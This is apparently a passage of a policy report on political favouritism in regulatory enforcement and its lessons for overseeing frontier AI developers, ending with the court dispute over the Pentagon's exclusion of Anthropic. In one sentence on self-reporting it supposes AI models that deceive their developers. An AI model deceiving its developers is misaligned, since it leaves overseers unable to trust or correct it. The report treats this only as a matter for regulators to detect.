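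The link between connections and deaths was much weaker under "no safety, no promotion" rules, which many provinces adopted during these years and which barred local officials from promotion unless their area met its safety target. In provinces that adopted the rules during the study, the death rate fell by 86% at connected companies and by 30% at the others. Provinces chose whether and when to adopt the rules, so this evidence is only suggestive. If connections were valuable mainly for avoiding safety inspections, connected companies should also have lost their extra profits once the rules arrived, but there is no clear sign that they did. Fisman and Wang suspect that these companies used their connections for other purposes, because under the new rules they began to receive fewer pollution fines than their peers.

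### Clean Air Act penalties in the United States

American companies can legally build political connections by donating to election campaigns, within limits. *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* (Heitz, Wang and Wang, 2021) uses close elections to separate the effect of having a connected politician in office from the effect of being the kind of company that seeks such connections.

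Suppose two companies each back a candidate for Congress in a race decided by less than five percentage points, and only one of the candidates wins. It is almost entirely luck which company gains a connection to a member of Congress, so if regulators then treat the two companies differently, the connection is the likely reason. Since real companies back many candidates, Heitz and colleagues measured the share of each company's candidates in close races who won. They related this share, for elections from 1980 to 2010, to enforcement of the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, in the year after each election.

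The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) investigated lucky and unlucky donors equally often, but lucky donors then received fewer penalties and smaller fines. When a company's share of winning candidates rose by 32 percentage points, a typical amount of variation in the data, its total penalties fell by about 4.4%. By the same estimate, a company whose candidates all won would pay about 13% less in penalties than one whose candidates all lost. These percentages are rough because most companies paid nothing in most years.

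The reduction in penalties was larger for companies connected to more powerful politicians, such as senior members of Congress or members of the committees that oversee the EPA and its budget. It was also larger for companies that mattered more to the politician, including those based in the same state and those that gave the legal maximum of $10,000. A company's penalties rose when politicians it had backed lost their seats. Heitz and colleagues also checked special elections, which are harder to plan for because they follow an unexpected death or resignation. Only 27 of these were close, but they showed the same pattern of lower penalties and no change in investigations.

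They report that ties to winning Republicans lowered penalties and that ties to winning Democrats had no effect. This difference looks less secure because, for the size of fines, the two estimates are almost identical and the Democratic one is just less precise.

If the discount had made companies careless, the air around their plants should have become dirtier. Heitz and colleagues matched each plant to the nearest government air monitor within two miles and tested seven measures of pollution. None showed a difference between lucky and unlucky donors that met the usual statistical standard. Carbon monoxide was slightly higher near the plants of lucky donors, but that difference met only a looser standard, which one test in ten would meet by chance.

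### Why one study finds harm and the other does not

Both studies suggest that politically connected companies receive lighter punishment. Their findings differ on whether anyone is hurt as a result, which is the question that matters most for AI safety.

The size of the favour is one likely explanation. The average company in the American data paid about $777,000 a year in total penalties, so even a 13% discount is worth only around $100,000, too little for a large manufacturer to redesign a smokestack. The deterrence model in the previous section predicts the same thing, since a small cut in the expected penalty barely changes how much a safety measure saves. In China, the protection looks close to complete, at least until somebody dies. Investigators also still visited the American companies. A manager who expects a visit but hopes for a lenient fine has more reason to keep the filters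 working than one who expects no visit.

The two studies also measure different kinds of connection. When a Chinese company hires a former mayor, it gains both a connection to the regulator and a new senior manager. If former politicians are more willing to trade safety for profit, deaths could rise even if inspectors showed the company no favour. Fisman and Wang reply that reckless managers should attract more fines, whereas the connected companies in their study received fewer, but the two effects could operate together. In the American study, an election changes a company's political connections without immediately changing anything inside the company. It is therefore a cleaner test of political protection alone, although the protection it tests is mild.

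The American finding is also weaker than it sounds. Air monitors up to two miles from a plant also pick up pollution from traffic and other nearby sources, so their readings are harder to attribute to a company than a worker's death is. The estimate for fine particles is compatible with both no change and a considerable increase. The study also looks only at the following year, which may be too soon for a company to let its equipment deteriorate.

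The interpretation that best fits both results is that strong protection leads to deaths, while a modest discount on fines does little measurable harm. Neither study tests this directly, and the two countries differ in many other ways.

### Punishment as well as favours

Neither of these studies can show retaliation, because each compares politically connected companies with unconnected ones. To detect retaliation, researchers need to observe companies that backed opponents of those in power.

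*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examines the tariffs that the first Trump administration imposed on Chinese goods in 2018, from which importers could request exemptions product by product. Officials approved 1,022 of the applications in the study and rejected 5,993, an approval rate of about 14.6%. The paper compares these decisions with companies' donations in the 2016 election cycle, before the tariffs existed. An increase of one standard deviation in donations to Republicans raised the chance of approval by 3.9 percentage points, while the same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.4 points. For an average application, the chance of approval would be 18.5% in the first case and 11.2% in the second.

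The result held when Fotak and colleagues left out particular industries and states, and when they looked only at cases where companies had applied for the same product and received different answers. Differences in what Republican donors import are therefore unlikely to explain it. Companies also did better if they hired a lobbyist who worked for the Trump administration before or afterwards. Merit still counted, since applications that met the official criteria did better.

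Fotak and colleagues found no relation between donations and approval in the same administration's separate exemption programme for steel and aluminium tariffs. An inspector general oversaw the Commerce Department's handling of that programme, whereas the programme for Chinese goods had no effective outside oversight. Oversight may explain why the results differ, but the two programmes also covered different products and had different staff. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers add that their findings concern a single administration. Earlier work on trade policy is mixed, and several of the studies they cite found that lobbying has little or no influence.

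Career staff can also bring political bias into enforcement. Chen, Kalmenovitz and Sosyura (2026), in *The Liberal Tilt of Financial Regulators*, examined 4,500 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. Democrats outnumbered Republicans four to one, and by more in senior posts. When an enforcement lawyer and a defendant had different politics, the SEC was less likely to drop the case, and it imposed larger penalties and more industry bans. This is a correlation, and Republican and Democratic defendants may commit different offences. Still, it gives the second Trump administration's defenders a serious argument. If career staff were already harsher on their political opponents, some of the cases the administration inherited may have been selective from the start, and dropping those cases would correct a bias.

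Heitz and colleagues cite several earlier studies suggesting that SEC enforcement is uneven, including one by Correia from 2014. They also cite evidence that the EPA enforces the Clean Water Act differently in states where presidential elections are close. In the EPA example, the favour goes to voters, and companies benefit because of where they happen to be located.

### Federal cases dropped since 2025

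*Canceled Corporate Enforcement* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the progressive advocacy group Public Citizen, counts 145 enforcement actions that federal agencies cancelled and 14 more that they froze in the second Trump administration's first year. By its count, these decisions benefited 166 corporations, 55 of which had ties to the administration. Thirty-one of the 55 had donated to Trump's inauguration or the new White House ballroom, the most common tie. Others had hired lobbyists allied with the administration, did business with Trump's private companies, or had former employees in government.

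Claypool also estimates that at least 18 corporations avoided $3.1 billion in penalties. More than half of that comes from the SEC's case against the cryptocurrency company Ripple, which gave $4.9 million to Trump's inauguration. The SEC had been seeking $1.95 billion, but under Trump it withdrew its appeal and accepted $125 million. The SEC might have lost the appeal, so not all of the difference is money that Ripple would otherwise have paid.

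The count establishes that a great deal of enforcement stopped, and that many beneficiaries had ties. But it cannot show favouritism, because it leaves out the companies whose cases continued. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, the database behind the count, covers more than 450 corporations. What matters is how many of those 450 had ties, and the answer changes the conclusion completely:

| Corporations with ties, out of 450 | Share of connected corporations with a case dropped or frozen | Share of the others |
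|---|---|---|
| 75 | 73% | 30% |
| 150 | 37% | 37% |
| 250 | 22% | 56% |

All three rows are consistent with 166 beneficiaries, 55 of them connected. The first would be striking evidence of favouritism, the second would show none, and the third would suggest that ties harmed companies. The true number is not obvious, because large American companies routinely donate to inaugurations. The tracker lists Apple, Adobe and AT&T as donors with cases still open, and Amazon still faced several other actions after benefiting from one dismissal.

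Public Citizen's *Trump’s Inauguration Donor Pool Includes $50 Million in Contributions from Corporations*, from April 2025, identified 58 inauguration donors facing at least 88 federal actions in total. Officials had dropped or halted cases against 17 of them, or 29%. By the administration's hundredth day, according to In These Times' *All You Fascists Bound to Lose*, the number of donors with dropped or halted cases had risen to 21, and agencies had dropped or halted at least 126 of the more than 500 actions on the list, about a quarter. If officials had dropped a quarter of all actions without regard to donations, roughly a third of companies facing one or two actions each would have had at least one dropped. The share among donors was similar. These figures don't show favouritism, but they are too coarse to rule it out, particularly in individual cases.

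Claypool's list includes ties other than donations, and some of them are weak. One company appears because a nominee for a senior EPA post had worked there for decades, and another because its chief executive was invited to a White House event. Defining ties this broadly raises the number of connected beneficiaries, but it would also raise the number of connected companies with open cases if researchers searched equally hard for their ties.

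A rival explanation is that the administration wanted less enforcement against everybody. It froze all investigations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and paused enforcement of the law against bribing foreign officials, which helped donors and non-donors alike. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Enforcement of Polluters Has Dropped Under Trump* (2026) reported an Environmental Integrity Project analysis, which found that the administration took fewer polluters to court in its first year than its predecessors had, including Trump's own first administration. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s Earnings Fraud, Auditor Liability Cases Plunge Under Trump* counted 20 SEC actions over financial reporting and auditing so far in the year, against an annual average of 79 since 2017. A general decline on this scale would benefit many politically connected companies even if officials never considered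 who had donated.

Scale AI's case shows how hard it is to infer favouritism from a single closed investigation. The company, which supplies training data to AI developers, gave $125,000 to the inauguration, and one of its former executives became the president's science adviser. In May 2025 the Labor Department closed an investigation into whether Scale AI had complied with wage law. The department's other actions point towards a general change of policy rather than a favour. It closed its investigations of Upwork and HireArt on the same day, and neither is among the companies Claypool identifies as having ties. Eight days earlier, the department had announced that it would stop enforcing a Biden-era rule on when workers count as contractors.

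The strongest hint in the other direction comes from cryptocurrency. The Daily Beast's *Billionaire Trump's Crypto Pals Let Off Easy as Investigators Back Down* relays a New York Times investigation that found the SEC had slowed, softened or abandoned several lawsuits against politically connected crypto companies. The exact numbers are uncertain because accounts conflict. In the version published under the same title by the news aggregator AllMind, the SEC dismissed, froze or settled 14 cases, eight of them involving companies or people with ties to Trump, and kept nine cases active, none of which had such ties.

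If those numbers are right, every connected defendant got relief, compared with six of the 15 others. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Unlike the wider count, this one includes the cases that continued, but it doesn't compare the charges. Many of the dropped cases accused companies of operating without registration, an offence that the new SEC leadership may have taken less seriously regardless of who committed it. If the cases that continued mostly allege fraud, the difference in charges could explain the pattern without political favoritism.

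A convincing study would code political ties consistently for every company in the database, match cases by agency and type of offence, and compare how often cases against companies with and without ties survived. The tariff study did roughly this for the first Trump administration, and the tracker already contains the raw data for a study of the second.

### What carries over to frontier AI

In the American pollution data, regulators opened investigations evenly across politically connected and other firms but closed them unevenly, so a watchdog who counted only investigations would have missed the unequal treatment. The most transferable lesson for overseeing AI developers is to track what happens after a regulator learns of a late report or a broken safety commitment.

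The tariff exemptions are probably the closest precedent for the American government's handling of AI models. An office with wide discretion and little outside oversight approved or denied each application. Fotak and colleagues estimate from share prices that an approval was worth about $51 million to the median company. If companies come to need official approval to release frontier models, the stakes will be far higher, and so will the temptation to reward and punish. This is only an analogy, and one difference is that tariff officials had no security reasons for secrecy.

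The methods transfer much less well. Suppose researchers followed seven developers for six years, with connections in half of the 42 firm-years, and a connection tripled the yearly chance of a serious incident from 5% to 15%. They would expect about one incident in the unconnected firm-years and three in the connected ones. Even if connections had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that wide more than half the time. Fisman and Wang had 35 times as many firm-years and still could not be sure about their violation reports.

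Political connection is also hard to define with so few companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft each gave between $750,000 and $1 million to Trump's inauguration, according to Public Citizen. A measure based on donations would count nearly every large American AI company as connected and leave almost none for comparison. Studying close elections would not help much either if the tie that matters is between a chief executive and the White House.

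The outcome is also hard to measure. A death at work is easy to define, and Fisman and Wang chose deaths over injuries because companies find them harder to hide. Even so, the share of Chinese companies reporting at least one death rose eightfold between 2007 and 2008, when stricter disclosure rules took effect. Mines did not become that much deadlier in a year, so a study that relied on the earlier figures would have measured companies' willingness to report deaths more than their safety.

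AI incident reports are much closer to the Chinese figures of 2007. Reporting duties are new, and in the self-reporting model above, political favour could lead a developer either to stay silent or to report freely, so the number of reports it files is a poor measure of its safety. A developer's safety spending and the amount of testing it publishes are easier to observe, but they are inputs, and nobody has yet established how much harm they prevent.

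The most serious AI accidents are also likely to be rarer than mining deaths. At least one worker died in 13.5% of the Chinese firm-years, often enough for investors to learn which companies were dangerous and for those companies to lose their protection while most of their workers were still alive. Fisman and Wang capped the most extreme death rates so that a few disasters would not dominate the averages. This is sound practice for mines, but preventing rare disasters is a large part of the purpose of AI oversight. A politically protected developer could cut its safety work and keep a clean record for years, and the first event to expose it might be a catastrophe.

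Following a single developer over time is the study design that transfers best to AI. Much of the Chinese study's strength came from tracking the same company as it gained and lost connections, and AI companies also fall out with governments and reconcile with them. But a developer that changes its politics in spring may release a far more capable model in summer. If an official then treats it differently, the reason could be its politics or the new model's capabilities.

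## Experiments and field studies of inspection and self-reporting

Experiments assign inspections at random, so neither a firm's politics nor its conduct affects whether it is inspected. No government has randomly assigned political favours, so none of these studies measures selective enforcement directly. They measure the benefit of enforcement without political interference, which is roughly what a country stands to lose if enforcement becomes politically selective.

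### What an inspection achieves

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, chose some of its inspection targets at random from firms in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 eligible firms that the regulator had not picked. Each comparison firm was in the same industry and part of the state as its match, had a single site and at least ten employees, and had gone two years without an inspection. Where several firms qualified, the researchers chose the one closest in size.

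After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. By this estimate, a typical firm that avoided its inspection through political connections would have about 10% more injuries than if it had been inspected.

The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that employers keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find gaps in those logs and order employers to fill them, so an inspection can raise a workplace's recorded injuries even as the workplace gets safer. Levine gave an example from the late 1980s in his testimony to Congress in June 2012. After federal officials fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

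The study found no clear evidence that the extra safety hurt inspected firms financially. By 2006, 4.4% of them had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Employment was an estimated 2.7% higher at inspected firms, with a plausible range from 0.5% lower to 5.8% higher. The range for sales was wider, from 8.4% lower to 8.8% higher, so the study estimates the effect on employment much more precisely than the effect on sales.

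The Department of Labor's review of the study rated its causal evidence as moderate, although Levine had told Congress that a randomised trial is the "gold standard" of evidence. The researchers never had the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its names, so they assembled the comparison group themselves, and inspectors had some say over which of the chosen firms they visited. The reviewers still attributed at least part of the fall in injuries to the inspections, because the two groups had shown similar trends beforehand.

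A later trial removes much of this doubt. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes the same three researchers' large study of a federal programme aimed at workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Their paper on the programme, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

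Neither study measures how the threat of inspection affects workplaces that nobody visits, so both probably understate the effect of enforcement. A politically protected firm also loses the incentive that this threat creates. Factory inspectors have an advantage over anyone who inspects an AI developer, though, because they can recognize a missing machine guard and know from decades of injuries which faults matter.

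### Why inspectors need discretion

Drawing every inspection at random would keep political favouritism out of the choice of whom to inspect. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested something close to this with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator doubled its rate of inspection at a randomly chosen half of the 960 industrial plants in the sample.

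Compliance with pollution limits rose by less than four percentage points from a base of 61%, a gain that is hard to distinguish from chance. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself. When left to its own judgement, the regulator inspected half the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times. Duflo and colleagues modelled these choices, and in their simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

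This is good evidence for discretion only if the regulator was choosing which plants to inspect based on their pollution. Duflo and colleagues check this in a supplement, using pollution readings that survey teams took at the end of the experiment and did not share with the regulator. Over the next year, among plants not assigned extra inspections, those with readings of at least five times the legal limit received about 0.67 more inspections than plants within the limit. The average plant received 1.4 inspections.

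The pattern held after the researchers controlled for the regulator's recent readings. Inspectors evidently knew things that weren't in those readings, perhaps from complaints or what they saw and smelled on earlier visits. A rule tying inspections strictly to past readings would have prevented them from using that knowledge.

Penalties also depended on the evidence. The officials who decided on them did not know whether an inspection report came from a plant in the extra-inspection group, and they responded to similar findings in similar ways. At each stage of a case, they left a plant alone about 86% of the time if there was no pollution reading, and still about 70% of the time if the reading was more than five times the limit.

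The threefold advantage deserves some caution. It comes from a simulation, and its model assumes that the regulator wants to reduce pollution, which a critic of a political regulator would dispute. Pollution, past enforcement and the plants' visible characteristics explain less than 30% of the variation in inspections. The rest could reflect accidents, complaints from neighbours or favours. Duflo and colleagues also concluded that the regulator's information was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

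Inspectors' discretion can look the same from outside whether it is guided by risk or by political loyalty, because both produce unequal treatment. An independent measure of danger can distinguish them by showing whether the unequal treatment follows the danger, as it did in Gujarat. If loyalty guided inspections, equally dirty plants would receive different numbers of visits depending on whom their owners supported.

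As a rough calculation, suppose that a random inspection reduces pollution by one unit, an inspection targeted by risk reduces it by three, and an inspection used to harass a critic with a clean record achieves nothing. A regulator that otherwise targets by risk would have to use more than two thirds of its inspections for harassment before random assignment did better.

That is a surprisingly strong case for tolerating imperfect discretion, but it assumes that the other third still reach the worst polluters. If political protection covers those polluters, a lottery becomes the better choice much sooner, because it will sometimes select them. The higher death rates at connected Chinese companies suggest that this is plausible. The calculation also ignores how the harassment might affect what firms are willing to tell the regulator.

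In the supplement, Duflo and colleagues also simulated how an honest regulator should spread its inspections. The less of the difference in pollution between plants it could observe, the more it should concentrate on the few plants that looked worst. Regulators of frontier AI see very little, so an honest one might well keep returning to a single developer, and repeated scrutiny of Birch would not by itself show bias.

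Governments can also target inspections by a published formula, a middle option between lotteries and free choice. Outsiders can check whether officials followed the formula, which they can't do when officials choose by hunch. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimated that the federal safety regulator could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where a statistical model predicted the greatest benefit. Sending them where the model predicted the most injuries would have prevented nearly as many. But the statistical model needed years of injury records from thousands of workplaces, and no comparable records exist for frontier AI models.

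I would guess that the most useful role for chance in AI oversight is a smaller one.

There are too few developers for a lottery among companies to be much use, but a regulator could randomly select which safety claims or internal uses of a model to check. Random checks would also show what officials miss when they choose what to inspect, as the extra visits did in Gujarat.

### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

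Many regulators rely on private auditors instead of their own inspectors. Gujarat has required private audits of highly polluting plants since 1996, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that this arrangement had largely failed. Independent engineers rechecked the auditors' measurements and found that 29% falsely showed a plant within the pollution limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

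Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but the measurements at a typical textile plant should have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking them at all. The regulator could strike off a dishonest auditor, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, but auditors with a reputation for leniency still got more work.

The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid each auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings, and in the second year more accurate auditors earned more. Auditors under the new terms were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more pollution where the new terms applied, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from choosing more honest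 auditors.

The plants then cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute. The exact size of the reduction is uncertain because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group heavily influence the estimate. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this to the regulator's habit of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which therefore faced the largest penalties if auditors reported accurately. The audits worked because the regulator was prepared to act on them. If officials have already decided to excuse Alder, an accurate audit will at most embarrass it.

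One of the two Gujarat studies finds that officials should choose whom to inspect, and the other finds that plants shouldn't choose who audits them. These findings are compatible because regulators and plants can have different goals. A plant wants a lenient auditor, whereas a regulator that wants less pollution has reason to look for the worst polluter. A regulator that wants to reward its friends no longer has that reason, so its choice of whom to inspect is about as trustworthy as a plant's choice of auditor.

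Random assignment is attractive for AI audits because it takes the choice of auditor away from both the developer and the government. If officials picked the auditors, Birch could expect a hostile one. The question of who chooses and pays the auditors will also arise for the audits that Illinois requires from 2028 and for those promised in the September 2026 accord. However, there may not be many qualified auditors to draw from. The Gujarat experiment also can't show which of its changes mattered most. Duflo and colleagues thought the changes depended on one another. A fixed fee, for example, does little if a plant can still choose a friendly auditor. Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to EPIC.

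### Confessing to the regulator

The US Environmental Protection Agency has had an Audit Policy since 1995. As Stafford explains in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, the agency reduces or waives civil penalties for violations that a company finds through a documented audit of itself, discloses, and corrects within 60 days. The reduction applies to the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of the offence, and the agency can still recover what the company gained by breaking the rule. The policy resembles the scheme in Kaplow and Shavell's model, where lower fines for those who confess lead violators to report themselves.

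Companies mostly disclosed minor violations. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 companies whose violations came to light in other ways. Large companies were more likely to use the policy. They tended to use it for violations of reporting rules, such as missing paperwork, and less for more serious emissions and permit violations. Disclosing a serious violation can leave a company worse off, even with a reduced penalty, if the regulator would probably never have found out. An AI regulator should expect the same pattern, with many disclosures of late forms and few of models that deceived their developers.

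Researchers disagree about whether inspections encourage companies to report their own violations. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that they do. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

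The choice of comparison group may explain part of the disagreement. Inspections are often how companies get caught, so a comparison group of caught violators probably includes many that regulators were already watching closely. Disclosers would then look no more heavily inspected than that group, even if inspections had prompted them to disclose. Short and Toffel's result also fits the theory better, since a firm has more reason to confess when it expects to be discovered and trusts that confessing will reduce its penalty. Their study is still observational, though, and facilities that attract inspectors may have more to disclose.

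*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators treated a firm's voluntary report of violations as a sign of good self-policing and moved enforcement resources elsewhere. This was justified on average, because firms that disclosed violations and committed to police themselves went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance.

In a 2008 version of the paper, however, Toffel and Short measured improvement by abnormal events that released toxic pollution. They found strong evidence of improvement among facilities with clean records but none among those with worse histories. A regulator that reduces scrutiny of every firm that self-reports will therefore be too lenient with some of the firms that most need watching.

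Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* reports Short's conclusion that companies that commit to policing themselves comply better, but only under certain conditions. Short and Toffel identify these conditions in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), a study of industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.

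Regular surveillance and explicit threats therefore had different effects. A government that threatens a developer may get it to sign a commitment but do little of the work. The finding about competitors suggests that excusing Alder could weaken Birch's commitment too. However, none of these studies assigned threats or promises at random, and the firms that volunteer without a threat may be those that would have improved anyway.

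### Aviation's protected reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports, and it still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

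NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected well over a million reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. An FAA rule bars the agency from using the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can also usually avoid a penalty, though the FAA may still record the violation.

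The FAA assures the pilot that it will not use the report itself as evidence. The protection is narrower than an amnesty, because the FAA can still act on anything it learns from another source. The assurance addresses the fear that kept firms silent in the earlier self-reporting example.

Airlines have similar programmes, and reporting to them can stop quickly when the terms are in doubt. In 2008 the programme for pilots at American Airlines lapsed because the company and the pilots' union could not agree on protection from discipline. The pilots had lost confidence in how the company would use their reports, although neither their flying nor federal safety law had changed.

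Nobody has tested protected reporting in a randomised trial, and flying became safer over these decades for many other reasons, including better aircraft and training. Still, the history of aviation reporting is good evidence that people report more freely to a body that can't punish them.

AI developers would be harder to protect than pilots. There are many thousands of pilots, so removing a name and a flight number hides who made the mistake. With three companies at the frontier, a report describing a model's unusual abilities would identify its developer almost at once. Pilots also report as individuals, while a developer's report passes through lawyers concerned about customers and share prices as well as regulators. A NASA-like body for AI could promise not to pass reports to enforcers, but in such a small industry a hostile official might still work out which company had reported. The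 promise would need to cover how the information is used as well as who supplied it.

### What connected firms tell investors

None of the work on self-reporting compares politically connected firms with others, but accounting researchers have made that comparison for financial reports, where there is far more data. *The Quality of Accounting Information in Politically Connected Firms* (Chaney, Faccio and Parsley, 2011) found that connected companies in many countries reported lower-quality earnings than similar companies without connections, meaning that their earnings were a worse guide to the cash the business produced.

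Chaney and colleagues found no sign that companies with poor reports were more likely to seek political connections. They suggest instead that connected companies can be vague because they face little penalty for it. Among companies without connections, those with poor reports paid more to borrow. Connected companies did not, perhaps because lenders expected the government to support them.

*Political Relationships, Global Financing, and Corporate Transparency* (Leuz and Oberholzer-Gee, 2006) found that Indonesian companies close to President Suharto's regime were less likely to issue securities abroad, which would have exposed them to more scrutiny. After Suharto fell, many of them struggled to build ties with the new government, performed badly and turned to foreign investors. They seem to have accepted more scrutiny once they lost political protection.

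Politics can also affect when bad news comes out. In *Political Incentives to Suppress Negative Information*, Piotroski, Wong and Zhang (2015) studied the share prices of Chinese companies around Communist Party congresses and the promotions of provincial leaders. Individual companies' share prices crashed less often during these events and more often afterwards, consistent with companies and local politicians holding back bad news.

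Some evidence points towards disclosure rather than secrecy. In *Auditor Choice in Politically Connected Firms* (2014), Guedhami, Pittman and Saffar found that connected companies were more likely to hire one of the four largest international accounting firms. They argue that investors suspect insiders at such companies of using their connections to enrich themselves, so the companies pay for a credible auditor to reassure investors. A connected firm's choice to hide or disclose information seems to depend on whom it needs to persuade.

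That is probably the part of this research that applies best to frontier AI. A developer with friends in office may still publish detailed safety tests if its customers, insurers or foreign regulators insist on them. The developer has less need to satisfy anyone else if the government is also its largest customer or can open markets for it.

In other respects, financial disclosure is a poor stand-in for safety disclosure. Companies report their finances under common accounting standards, and many false figures come to light when the expected cash doesn't arrive. AI developers choose many of their own tests and thresholds. A misleading claim about a model's safety may go unchallenged until something goes wrong, and investors may have little reason to look for it if most of the harm would fall on other people. The accounting studies could understate how much a protected developer would hide,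 because outsiders have the means and motive to check financial reports.

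## The court record on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Lawsuits against the government produce evidence that statistical studies can't, because officials have to hand over the documents behind their decision and defend their reasons to a judge. Anthropic brought two cases against the Pentagon in March 2026, after officials labelled the company a supply chain risk. One court found that the officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them, while the other found that they had lawfully excluded a supplier that refused an essential contract term.

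### The dispute over two contract terms

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026 the military's terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

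The two limits existed only as written terms. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use. The Pentagon accepted the limits for about two years. During that time it granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. The Pentagon replied that no supplier should hold a veto over lawful military decisions. It also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals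 Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, so the dispute was largely about who sets the limits.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the defence secretary), ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. The same month Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and newspapers began to cover the negotiations. On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

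Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation on social media and barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3.

At about the same time, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide AI to the Pentagon. Lin mentions the agreement only when describing a press report of a memo from Amodei to his staff. In the memo, Amodei dismissed the agreement's "safety layer" as "safety theater" and wrote that officials disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, favoured AI regulation, and had kept its red lines. The memo is weak evidence of why officials acted, because Amodei was writing about a rival hours after losing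 a customer.

OpenAI's contract could provide the comparison that is usually missing from claims of political selection. If the Pentagon gave OpenAI the limits it had refused Anthropic, that would be strong evidence of political selection. If OpenAI accepted the disputed clause unchanged, the companies' different choices would explain their different treatment without politics. Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that other vendors had never raised its concerns, which suggests that OpenAI accepted the clause. Lin did not compare the contracts.

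### Why there were two cases

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Congress provided a different route to court for each. Anthropic could challenge a designation under the first, a 2010 law known as section 3252, before a federal trial judge. A company excluded under the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, can ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the decision, as *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains. Anthropic filed a case in each court on March 9. Neither case tested the export controls that the government placed on two of Anthropic's models in June.

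The two laws also define the danger differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, or otherwise subvert it. The 2018 law covers "any person", and its list of forbidden acts ends with the broader phrase "otherwise manipulate". An honest but stubborn supplier could fall under the second definition but not the first. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account of the appeal ruling, reports that the D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law.

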